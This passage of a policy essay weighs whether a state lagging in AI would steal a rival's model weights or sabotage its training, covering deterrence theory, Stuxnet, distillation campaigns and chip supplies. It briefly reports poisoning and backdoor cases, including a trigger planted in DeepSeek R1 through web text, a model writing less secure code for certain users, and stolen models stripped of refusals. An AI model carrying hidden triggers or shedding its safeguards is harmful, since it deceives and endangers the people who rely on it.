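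This is compatible with the theory, because a state fears the gap between its AI and its rival's. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader who largely defends MAIM goes further and calls the theft of weights arguably a type of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap. That stretches the word "maiming", because theft leaves the victim's project working. Still, the comment shows that the two schools differ little over motive and disagree instead about whether a lagging state will still be able to steal weights when it matters, and whether a stolen model will be enough.

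Delaney acknowledges, however, that China has much less computing power and might be unable to compete even with the same models. This happens in *AI 2027*, where the theft only delays China's decision about whether to let the Americans pull too far ahead to catch. The scenario and the theory can therefore be read as describing successive stages, in which a lagging state steals models while copies keep it close to the leader, and considers sabotage once they no longer do.

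Some states would reach the later stage immediately. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. A stolen model would help Russia with hacking or weapons research but would not make it competitive in AI, and Russia would lose little if everyone's AI slowed down.

Hendrycks and Khoja also single out Russia. They warn that a nation with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. Both defend the theory, and they treat theft and sabotage as alternatives that each make war less likely. If they are right, making its weights impossible to steal would not make a leading state safe, because its most desperate rivals would be left with only the more violent options. Delaney accordingly lists forgoing SL5 among the policies that a supporter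 of MAIM might favour. Weaker security would let rivals see what a project was doing and disrupt it by hacking, with less need for missiles.

### Unclear red lines

Most critics of MAIM have asked whether it would keep the peace as nuclear deterrence has. A lagging state only has to decide whether sabotage is worth attempting. Something that makes the standoff unstable may also make sabotage more likely, so each objection to MAIM has to be assessed separately for its effect on stability and its effect on the lagging state's decision.

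Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, the launch of a missile, but AI has no equivalent. Wildeford and Delaney expect a leader to advance in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the line, because thousands of AI systems designing their successors would take months to reach superintelligence, and rivals could find and disrupt them in that time. MIRI thinks that is too late. On some forecasts the final acceleration would be over before anyone could respond, and even on slower ones a rival that waited for this line would have almost no margin. An earlier line would also be hard to draw, because a model trained to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, and developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do or how much they will improve it after training.

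Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no one has tested the threshold. States can also clarify their limits over time. If talking fails, a small act of sabotage shows the rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney compares this to Russian flights near NATO territory, where Russia does not know exactly what would get an aircraft shot down but is more careful because it could happen.

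The reply works for deterrence by open threats, but less well for covert sabotage, which is near the bottom of the escalation ladder and supposed to come early. A developer whose training run fails for no apparent reason learns nothing about red lines. To send a message, the saboteur must let the victim know that it was sabotaged, and roughly by whom, which gives up much of the protection of secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. That may be so, but then sabotage is only one more risk of running a project and carries no demand that the developer could satisfy.

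Vague red lines do little to stop a lagging state that only wants to slow its rival down, because it can start sabotaging whenever it likes. But it has to decide when to start without a clear signal, and a government that is unsure whether the danger has arrived may find it easier to copy the latest model and wait.

### What rivals can see

A state also has to know what its rival is doing. Wildeford and Delaney fear that developers could hide projects underground or spread training over many sites, and that foreigners would struggle to assess even an open project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the first RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worried that this uncertainty would lead governments to watch each other with near-paranoia and misread what they saw. They predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

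*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state that needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed a line cannot credibly threaten to attack when the rival crosses it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but that amounts to blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

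Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would be just as frightened and ignorant if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. This defence is fair, but in making it they concede most of the critics' description of the world. A lagging state that cannot see a rival's project clearly may attack too early, against a project that was no threat, or too late.

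If a state learns what is happening inside a rival's project from its own spies and hackers, it already has much of the access it would need to steal the model. So the better it can judge when to sabotage, the more likely it is to be able to steal the model instead. By contrast, the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja favour would let an inspector confirm what a data centre was doing without getting a copy of the model.

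### Recovery from damage

The most important objection for a lagging state's choice is that AI developers can recover from sabotage. MIRI points out that they monitor training closely and may notice interference long before a run ends. They can then return to the last sound saved version and continue, losing only some progress. Developers can also rebuild a data centre or move the work to another. Mazarr repeats a claim from his earlier commentary with RAND colleagues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

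War games have had similar results. According to MIRI, the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other covertly in exercises such as the one based on *AI 2027*, and both projects continue more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes stop AI development in a game, though he admits that the sample is limited. *AI 2027*'s own forecast is even less favourable to the lagging state, with Chinese sabotage cutting the American research multiplier by at most 5%.

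Deterrence specialists distinguish denial, which convinces an opponent that its project will fail, from punishment, which convinces it that success would bring too much harm in other ways. MAIM relies mainly on denial. MIRI argues that if sabotage only delays a project, it cannot deter a government that thinks the prize is world dominance, and the lagging state will have to threaten punishment, which is far more dangerous. Rehman and colleagues add that the threat of sabotage gives a developer little reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival wrecks it.

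Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone. A leader that expects sabotage must spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on research. It may avoid the riskiest methods if its rivals have threatened to attack those. And if it carries on regardless, its rivals will at least know what kind of opponent they face. Delaney adds that sabotage might do damage without destroying anything. If China planted hidden flaws in an American model, or claimed to have done so, the American military might not trust the model with anything important. A false claim would take a lagging state very little effort, although the developer could counter it by checking the model or training it again.

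All this suggests that sabotage is more likely to slow a rival's programme than to stop it. A delay may still be worthwhile for a state that is six months behind and needs three more months to finish a better model. But the state needs some idea of how long the delay will be, and the best-known precedent suggests that this is hard to know.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. The most famous of these is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted responsibility, but most experts think they built it together. Stuxnet is a favourable test of the theory because the attackers were among the most capable in the world and had years to prepare.

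According to MIRI, the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. That is consistent with outside analysts' estimates of about 1,000 machines broken out of the roughly 9,000 installed at Natanz. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

Estimates of how long the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme run from almost nothing to about two years. American officials reportedly put the delay at 18 months to two years, while sceptics pointed to Iran's rising uranium output. They disagree partly about what to measure. Output is recorded, but the delay is the difference between what Iran did and what it would have done without the worm, which nobody can observe. Iran's centrifuges were an old design that broke down often, and sanctions made parts hard to get, so some of any shortfall would have happened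 anyway. But output might have risen faster without the worm, so the rise does not rule out a delay. Officials who supported the operation also had a motive to judge it a success.

A state that sabotaged an AI project would have the same trouble. It might learn that a training run had gone badly without knowing whether the developer had lost two weeks or six months, or whether the run would have gone badly anyway. Overestimating the delay would lead it to relax while its rival pulled ahead, and underestimating the delay might lead it to escalate unnecessarily.

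If an attack disabled 11% of a developer's chips for six months, the developer would lose about three weeks' worth of computing. It could probably reduce the loss by giving its most important work priority on the remaining chips. However, chips might be harder to replace than Iran's centrifuges, because Iran made its own centrifuges, while American developers depend on foreign factories. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about how long a powerful state could block the supply of chips, the effects of an attack on the supply chain would last much longer than those of an attack on the chips themselves.

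The analogy with Stuxnet fails because the attackers wanted delay for a different purpose than a lagging AI state would. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and was not racing Iran to build one. Any delay Stuxnet caused was useful for sanctions and diplomacy, even if Iran later made up the lost time. A lagging AI state would have to use the time to catch up or to persuade the leader to negotiate. Otherwise, a delay like the one Stuxnet may have caused would only postpone the outcome it feared. Two years would matter a great deal if the leader were six months ahead, but nobody can be confident that even Stuxnet caused a delay that long.

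### Retaliation and escalation

Sabotage might also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering an attack on American AI would have to weigh the risk of American dominance some years off against the risk of nuclear war now, and might well prefer to wait. The leading state could strengthen this deterrent by committing in advance to massive retaliation.

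Hendrycks and Khoja regard an attempt at total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as a proportionate defence against it. They expect governments to accept this view as they understand the stakes, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. The escalation ladder should also help, because a state can start with a small step and give its rival time to reconsider.

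But the example of a successful vague threat that proponents cite to show that MAIM could work also counts against their argument. If fear of an American nuclear response has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, it should also keep them from attacking the power stations that supply AI data centres, which is one of the obvious ways to disrupt the centres openly.

This objection applies less to small covert operations, since a state is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run. But small operations are also the most likely to achieve only a short delay, so the sabotage that a lagging state could most easily get away with is the least likely to keep it from falling behind. Theft has less of this problem, because great powers routinely spy on each other and even a completely successful theft damages nothing.

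Mazarr raises a further problem with timing. If the leading state reaches superintelligence before it is attacked, it may be able to prevent the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry. The lagging state knows this and therefore has a reason to attack early, when it is least sure that the danger is real. This makes the standoff unstable, which is Mazarr's point, and also makes sabotage more likely than it would be in a calmer contest.

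### Conditions for a stable standoff

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), describes four possible futures, including a regime called "Threat of Sabotage". In this regime, countries keep each other's AI at a low level by sabotaging more ambitious projects or deterring them with the threat of sabotage. Its main attraction is that it requires little formal cooperation. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, the risks of losing control of AI and of a lasting bad political order as medium, and the risk of misuse by terrorists and criminals as low.

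Stability in this regime depends on three things: how much countries can see of each other's projects (visibility), how well they can disrupt them (sabotage capability), and how long a country would need to advance in secret from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one (breakout time). The regime holds only if rivals can detect a breakout and stop it before that time is up. For example, if breakout took six months and rivals needed four to notice it, they would have two months to stop it. If an algorithmic discovery cut breakout to three months, they would notice it too late.

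Barnett and Scher think today's training methods probably favour stability because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips and is hard to conceal. But if a small amount of further training could make an existing model dangerous, rivals might get no warning. AI systems that could do AI research by themselves would shorten breakout times even where computing power was scarce. Sabotage could also become less effective with use, because each attack reveals a method and prompts the victim to defend against it. A lagging state that relied on sabotage for years would need a steady supply of new methods against an opponent with better AI.

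States could adjust all three quantities. As an example of increasing visibility, Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. To lengthen breakout times, countries could dismantle data centres or chip factories, as naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They could even make their own projects easier to sabotage. With enough of these measures, the regime would need little sabotage and would resemble the outcome Barnett and Scher prefer, an agreed system for halting AI development. But a lagging state might not be offered such terms, and the leader would have to give up most of its advantage to accept them.

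The deterrence theorists' condition most relevant to theft is that projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the weights, yet open enough for rival states to see inside and disrupt them. That is roughly SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale, which a leading intelligence agency could probably defeat. A regime that left projects open to sabotage by the lagging state would therefore leave them open to theft as well. By Delaney's reasoning, a state that can keep stealing has less need to sabotage, provided it has the chips to use the stolen weights.

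RAND researchers think the leading state should make its AI hard to disrupt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose discouraging attacks by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr similarly recommends that the United States harden, hide and disperse its AI infrastructure, and that both countries promise not to attack each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think a heavily hardened race would cause panic, because rivals would lose the milder ways of interfering. Hardening might also shift rivals towards theft. Dispersal protects a developer from an attack on any one site, but each additional site with a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from, unless the developer secures every site equally well.

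## Why a lagging state might need neither

A lagging state can train its models on the answers of a rival's models, hire the rival's engineers, rent or smuggle chips, and give its own models away to win users. None of this puts it ahead, but it might keep the gap small at much less risk than stealing weights or sabotaging a training run. China has companies doing all of these things. Scenario writers and deterrence theorists, by contrast, expect a lagging state to fall so far behind that it has to do something drastic.

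### A race for reach

In April 2026 a Georgetown University researcher told a US congressional commission that until recently China had only limited motives to steal American AI. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) argued that the two countries have different goals. American companies want the most capable system whatever it costs, and ultimately one that can improve itself, while China wants its models to be widely used. Chinese developers give away models that are good enough for many purposes and cheaper to develop, and they have taken the lead in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Even large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

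Being six months behind matters much less in that race. A free model that matches the best American model from six months ago can still take customers from the newest one. Lohn adds that cheap Chinese models weaken the leverage the United States would otherwise have as the world's supplier of AI.

The Chinese government's behaviour supports this account. It blocks American AI services, which the American companies do not offer in China anyway. Washington loosened its controls on chip exports in late 2025, but the US commerce secretary told the Senate the following April that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. According to Lohn, Beijing would rather build up its own chip industry, even if that means shortages. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the Chinese government pools its researchers and builds an enormous data centre to catch up.

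Beijing also worries that a foreign model might carry its designers' political views or a hidden trigger that its developer could use later. In a domestic example, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when users said they were working for Tibetans or Uighurs. A stolen American model would raise the same suspicion, and Beijing could not ask its developer for reassurance.

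Lohn calls China's incentives mixed. He points out that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips against the wishes of both the American and Chinese governments. The companies seem to want American technology more than the state does.

### Why the motive to steal is growing

Lohn thought this restraint was weakening, mainly because the best models had become useful for hacking. In 2025 XBow, a company that builds AI to find security flaws, found more of them than any human on a leading bug-hunting leaderboard. Anthropic later released Mythos, but only to selected organisations. A Chinese agency can learn a good deal about an ordinary American model by signing up under a false name. Because it can't do that with Mythos, Lohn thought China would have to steal the model to find out what it can do.

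American developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. Lohn thinks this makes the companies more tempting targets. It does not necessarily make the weights more tempting, because a list of flaws is a tiny file that a thief could use the same day without AI chips.

Companies are also writing down more of what their engineers know, so that AI systems can use it. Stolen blueprints have often been of little use to thieves who lacked the people to make them work. For example, Lohn says the machines that print the most advanced chips need engineers with decades of experience to keep them running. If that experience is in digital records, a spy can copy it along with the blueprints.

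As long as the leader sells access to its best models, a lagging state's companies can learn from them as customers, even if they have to lie about who they are.

### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They used the examples to improve Qwen, a model made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because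 it saves money, since a team pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

The stronger model can also score the copyist's model on its attempts at a task, and training then rewards the attempts that scored well. Copyists particularly want step-by-step reasoning. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes it as the most expensive ability to build and the one in which American laboratories lead most clearly.

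Distillation leaves out a lot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), distinguishes pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and takes enormous computing power, from post-training, which refines how it does particular tasks. A rival's answers help mainly with post-training, so a lagging state still needs its own large model and the chips to pretrain it. It picks up the skills it asks about but may miss others it would get by stealing the weights, including abilities that the public version refuses to use.

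The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs. Relying on distillation may suit a state competing for reach, but it would be a poor plan for one that expected the decisive breakthrough to stay inside the leader's laboratory.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's share is about 14 times as large as the Shanghai training set. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic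 later accused Alibaba of a bigger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June.

Anthropic drew these findings largely from its own records, although it says other companies saw some of the same activity. The company campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China and presented the findings as an argument for them.

The US government took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" copying. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

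On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no direct evidence that the government had directed or coordinated the campaigns. The advisory is therefore better evidence of what Chinese companies do than of a government strategy.

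In the sentence CNN quotes, the advisory cites the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is important. This evidence is weak because millions of exchanges show how much the companies wanted the answers, but not how much the answers improved their models.

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the American talk of distillation a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited that progress to self-reliance. Moonshot says the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from a new architecture, not distillation. In private, the two governments may disagree less about the facts. An American official told Reuters that Chinese regulators, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual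 property, but made no firm commitments.

### How much copying explains

Another American claim is that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Mahmood (2026) sides with the official in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and thinks repeated copying explains such a steady lag better than independent invention does. He may be right, but a follower that learned from published research and had fewer chips could also stay a steady few months behind.

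Late 2026 is more informative, because American companies had become better at blocking attempts to copy their models' answers. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights). A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Z.AI relied on copied answers enough that a shortage of them delayed its flagship model. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

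The great advantage of distillation for a lagging state is its low risk. Lohn is unsure whether American law forbids it as hacking, copyright infringement or economic espionage. American companies can close the accounts used for it, and American officials have threatened sanctions. But anyone who loses an account can open another, while replacing a government's only spy inside a laboratory may take years.

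### Engineers and chips

Experienced engineers have judgement that a state can't get from a weights file. China has recruited researchers abroad through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, and Lohn says it has also used coercion. He thinks American policies that put off foreign researchers have helped China recruit. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degrees in China. He treats them as a security risk, which is unfair to most of them, but a Chinese company could also try to hire them legally.

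Chinese companies have several ways around the shortage of chips, including smuggling them and renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large rentals of this kind, and some operators already serving Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Moonshot relies heavily on these data centres. A person familiar with its operations said that losing them entirely could lengthen the time between its major models from about six months to more than a year.

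The Chinese developers Z.AI and DeepSeek are better placed because they have worked with Huawei to build systems on its domestic chips. But Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China still struggles to make enough computing power for training, and that 2027 will be a critical year for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term, but thinks being forced to use Chinese chips could eventually leave the industry less exposed to foreign restrictions.

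Keeping up cheaply without theft or sabotage was therefore getting harder at the end of 2026, just as the leader's best models were becoming more worth stealing. A state that needed neither in 2025 could conclude in 2027 that it needs one or both.

### The gap in public and in private

Estimates of China's lag are fairly close. Lohn puts it at about half a year, and Just Security gives an average of about seven months since 2023. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said in June 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months. Mahmood's figure of seven months comes from an index by the research group Epoch AI. Because Chinese companies lead in open models, these numbers also roughly measure the gap between the best closed and open models. However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that Stanford's AI Index suggests Chinese models have largely caught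 up in quality.

An average can hide a serious weakness. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and found it significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the September advisory. If the agencies are right, a large distillation campaign did not bring Moonshot level in hacking, the skill that Lohn thinks gives China its strongest new reason to steal. That may be because Moonshot asked Claude for other things, or because Claude refused to help with hacking.

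All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Suppose a Chinese model released today matches an American one released six months ago, and the American company is already using a successor that it will sell in three months. By the same measure, the Chinese developer is nine months behind the model its rival is using. If the company never sells the successor, the public gap could stay at six months while the real gap kept growing. The scenarios in which the lagging state steals or sabotages depend on this hidden part of the gap, and distillation does nothing to close it.

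China may also have better models than it has released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Americans would be arrogant to rule this out. Outsiders cannot be sure, but Chinese developers have less computing power to spare for models they do not release, and those that compete for users have a reason to publish their best work. Counting unreleased models would therefore probably widen the US lead.

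### The public record of theft and sabotage

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer was of files about computing infrastructure, not model weights. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account while pursuing business with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of these files, which described Google's AI chips, networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This information would help someone build the infrastructure to train models.

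In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period charged, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

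The FBI had hailed the verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The August ruling leaves a case in which Ding stole from his employer and founded a company in China. He applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in late 2023, after the period the judge considered. Mahmood's brief, written before the ruling, describes him as having collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers.

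As of December 2026 there seems to be no publicly established case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Mahmood had strong reason to cite one in April, because he wants Congress to act against Chinese theft, but he offers only the Ding case and a report that company insiders believe foreign states regularly steal weights. In September Google's threat analysts warned that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code, but this doesn't show that any weights were stolen, and the hackers' motives ranged from espionage to extortion. The lack of a public case is only modestly reassuring, because a company may not notice a theft and a government that does may keep quiet.

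There is even less evidence of Chinese sabotage. Despite his title, Mahmood writes mostly about what China "may soon" do, such as corrupting training data or taking data centres offline. His main example of China already slowing American development is that it made DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports, which keeps talent in China but doesn't damage any training run. The one real case of tampering he describes happened to a Chinese model. In 2025 a Western researcher planted a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's R1 by altering text on the internet, guessing that developers would train on it.

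## What a state with less computing power gains from stolen weights and from delay

Writers who expect theft and those who expect sabotage disagree largely about how fast a lagging state could advance with a stolen model. If a copy would bring the state close to the leader, stealing one is worth considerable risk, but if the state would still be years behind, it has more reason to hold the leader back. Much depends on the state's supply of chips, because it needs them for almost everything it might do with stolen weights.

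### Uses for a stolen model

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run the model to write software, search foreign networks for flaws or sift intercepted messages. The chips that run a model have to hold its weights in memory. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, has 80 gigabytes, so the 8-terabyte model in Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 would fill 100 of them. A system of that size can serve many users at once. Most states with a serious intelligence service could obtain a few hundred chips, which would be enough to give their hackers or weapons designers access to the model. They would run short only if they wanted to run thousands of copies continuously.

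AI research needs far more computing power. Copies of the model can propose ideas, write the code for experiments and interpret the results, but the state that stole it needs chips to run both these AI researchers and their experiments. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run a tenth as many AI researchers with the same resources each, or run more of them and make them wait for chips. Either way, it gets less research out of the same model than the developer does. This disadvantage may be small while AI only assists people. In *AI 2027*, a China that stole Agent-1 in early 2026 would speed up its research by nearly 50%, about as much as OpenBrain had sped up its own. The disadvantage should grow as AI does more of the work.

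A thief can also use the stolen model to produce data for training another model, a method called distillation. With the weights in hand, the thief doesn't need fake accounts to do this, and nobody can cut off its access. It can also remove the model's refusals and record the probability the model gives to every possible next word, whereas a paying customer usually sees only the word selected. Generating the data and training on it both take chips, but the result can be a smaller model that needs much less computing power to run. This may be the best use of the stolen weights for a state short of chips.

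Banerjee lists several other motives, most of which matter less to a state. He doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since a country such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and the victim could respond by releasing its own best model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but would have little reason to if free models were only a couple of months behind. A hacker with strong views about open software might publish the weights, but a state that did so would harm its diplomatic relations by revealing what it had stolen. The remaining motives are to misuse a model without safeguards, which a state could do with few chips, and to speed up AI research, which would require a great many.

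### China's share of the chips

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power in 2026 run from about 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different things. The low figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch's later count uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

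The highest figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every chip that Chinese companies can use. It estimates the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, out of about 20 million worldwide. Chips rented abroad make up about 1.03 million of these, domestic chips 0.9 million, legal imports 0.46 million and smuggled chips 0.45 million. The estimate ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million because smugglers and cloud companies do not publish their figures. Epoch's estimate for smuggling alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total.

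The rented chips would be of little use to a government that had stolen an American model, because loading it onto a foreign company's servers in Malaysia would be reckless. Excluding the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's, which is close to Epoch's customs figure. On that figure, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 16, which is closer to what a count of openly owned chips would show.

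The national ratio may exaggerate China's disadvantage, because several companies share the American total. Google has the most, with about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If the Chinese government gave one project every chip in the country, Google would have only two and a half to three times as much computing power as that project. But those chips are of different types and spread across many sites, and companies competing for users would have to give up the chips they need to serve those users. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is less than a twentieth of the computing power located in China, and 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

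Adapting a stolen model to Chinese chips would also take time. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn’t About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the chips' software as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. Chinese developers can train models on these chips, but it costs more, and they prefer Western chips when they can get them.

China will probably fall further behind in computing power for some years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if smuggling raised Huawei's memory supply to ten times the domestic supply expected in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

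Washington could ease China's shortage of computing power faster than Huawei can, by allowing chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Beijing had bought none of the newly permitted chips by April. A government that wanted to get the most out of a stolen model would have reason to buy them.

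### An illustrative example

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much time theft and sabotage might each gain. One unit of progress is what people could achieve in a month of AI research without AI help. The leader is 12 units short of a threshold that its rival fears, such as AI that can take over AI research completely. At 3 units a month, it will get there in four months. The lagging state is 6 units further back, so it has 18 to go. At 1.5 units a month, it will take twelve months, arriving eight months after the leader.

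The lagging state now steals the leader's best model. It takes a month to get the copy working, then starts from where the leader stood on the day of the theft, 12 units from the threshold. The better model raises the state's pace to 2 units a month, so it needs another six months. It reaches the threshold after seven months instead of twelve, and is three months late instead of eight.

Sabotage alone would have to stop the leader's work completely for five months to help the lagging state as much as the theft did. For the lagging state to catch up, the halt would have to last eight months without a theft, or three months after one.

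In general, theft is worth a halt of this many months:

**(X + G)/v − X/v′ − a**

Here *X* is the leader's distance from the threshold and *G* is the gap between the two states, both in units. The lagging state covers *v* units a month before the theft and *v′* after it, and it needs *a* months to put the copy to use. In the example, the theft saves 12 − 6 − 1, or five months. Skipping the gap saves four months and the faster pace saves two, but getting the copy to work takes one.

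This calculation favors the thief because it treats the leader's model as containing all of the leader's research. If Banerjee is right that weights reveal little about how a developer does its research, the thief would have to redo some of that work before it could build a better model. In the extreme case, the stolen model would speed up the thief's work without closing any of the gap. The thief would then need 1 + 18/2, or ten months, so the theft would save only two months. A spy who also stole the algorithmic secrets could recover much of the difference.

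The example also leaves out part of the lagging state's disadvantage. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, and its research multiplier applies only to the algorithms. A state that had caught up in research could still lack the computing power to train as large a model as its rival.

It also favors the saboteur, since few attacks stop all work for months. Without a complete halt, the lagging state would have to cut the leader's pace by 43% for seven months to catch up after the theft. If it had not stolen the weights, it would have to cut the pace by two-thirds for a year. Dean's highest figure for Chinese sabotage of American research is 5%, which would delay this leader by about six days.

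An attack on the chip supply might last long enough, but it could also slow the attacker. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. That estimate measures general exposure rather than that of AI developers, so it only suggests how China would fare in such a contest. Still, a blockade of Taiwan that slowed both countries would help the lagging state less than its effect on the leader would suggest.

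### A weaker state

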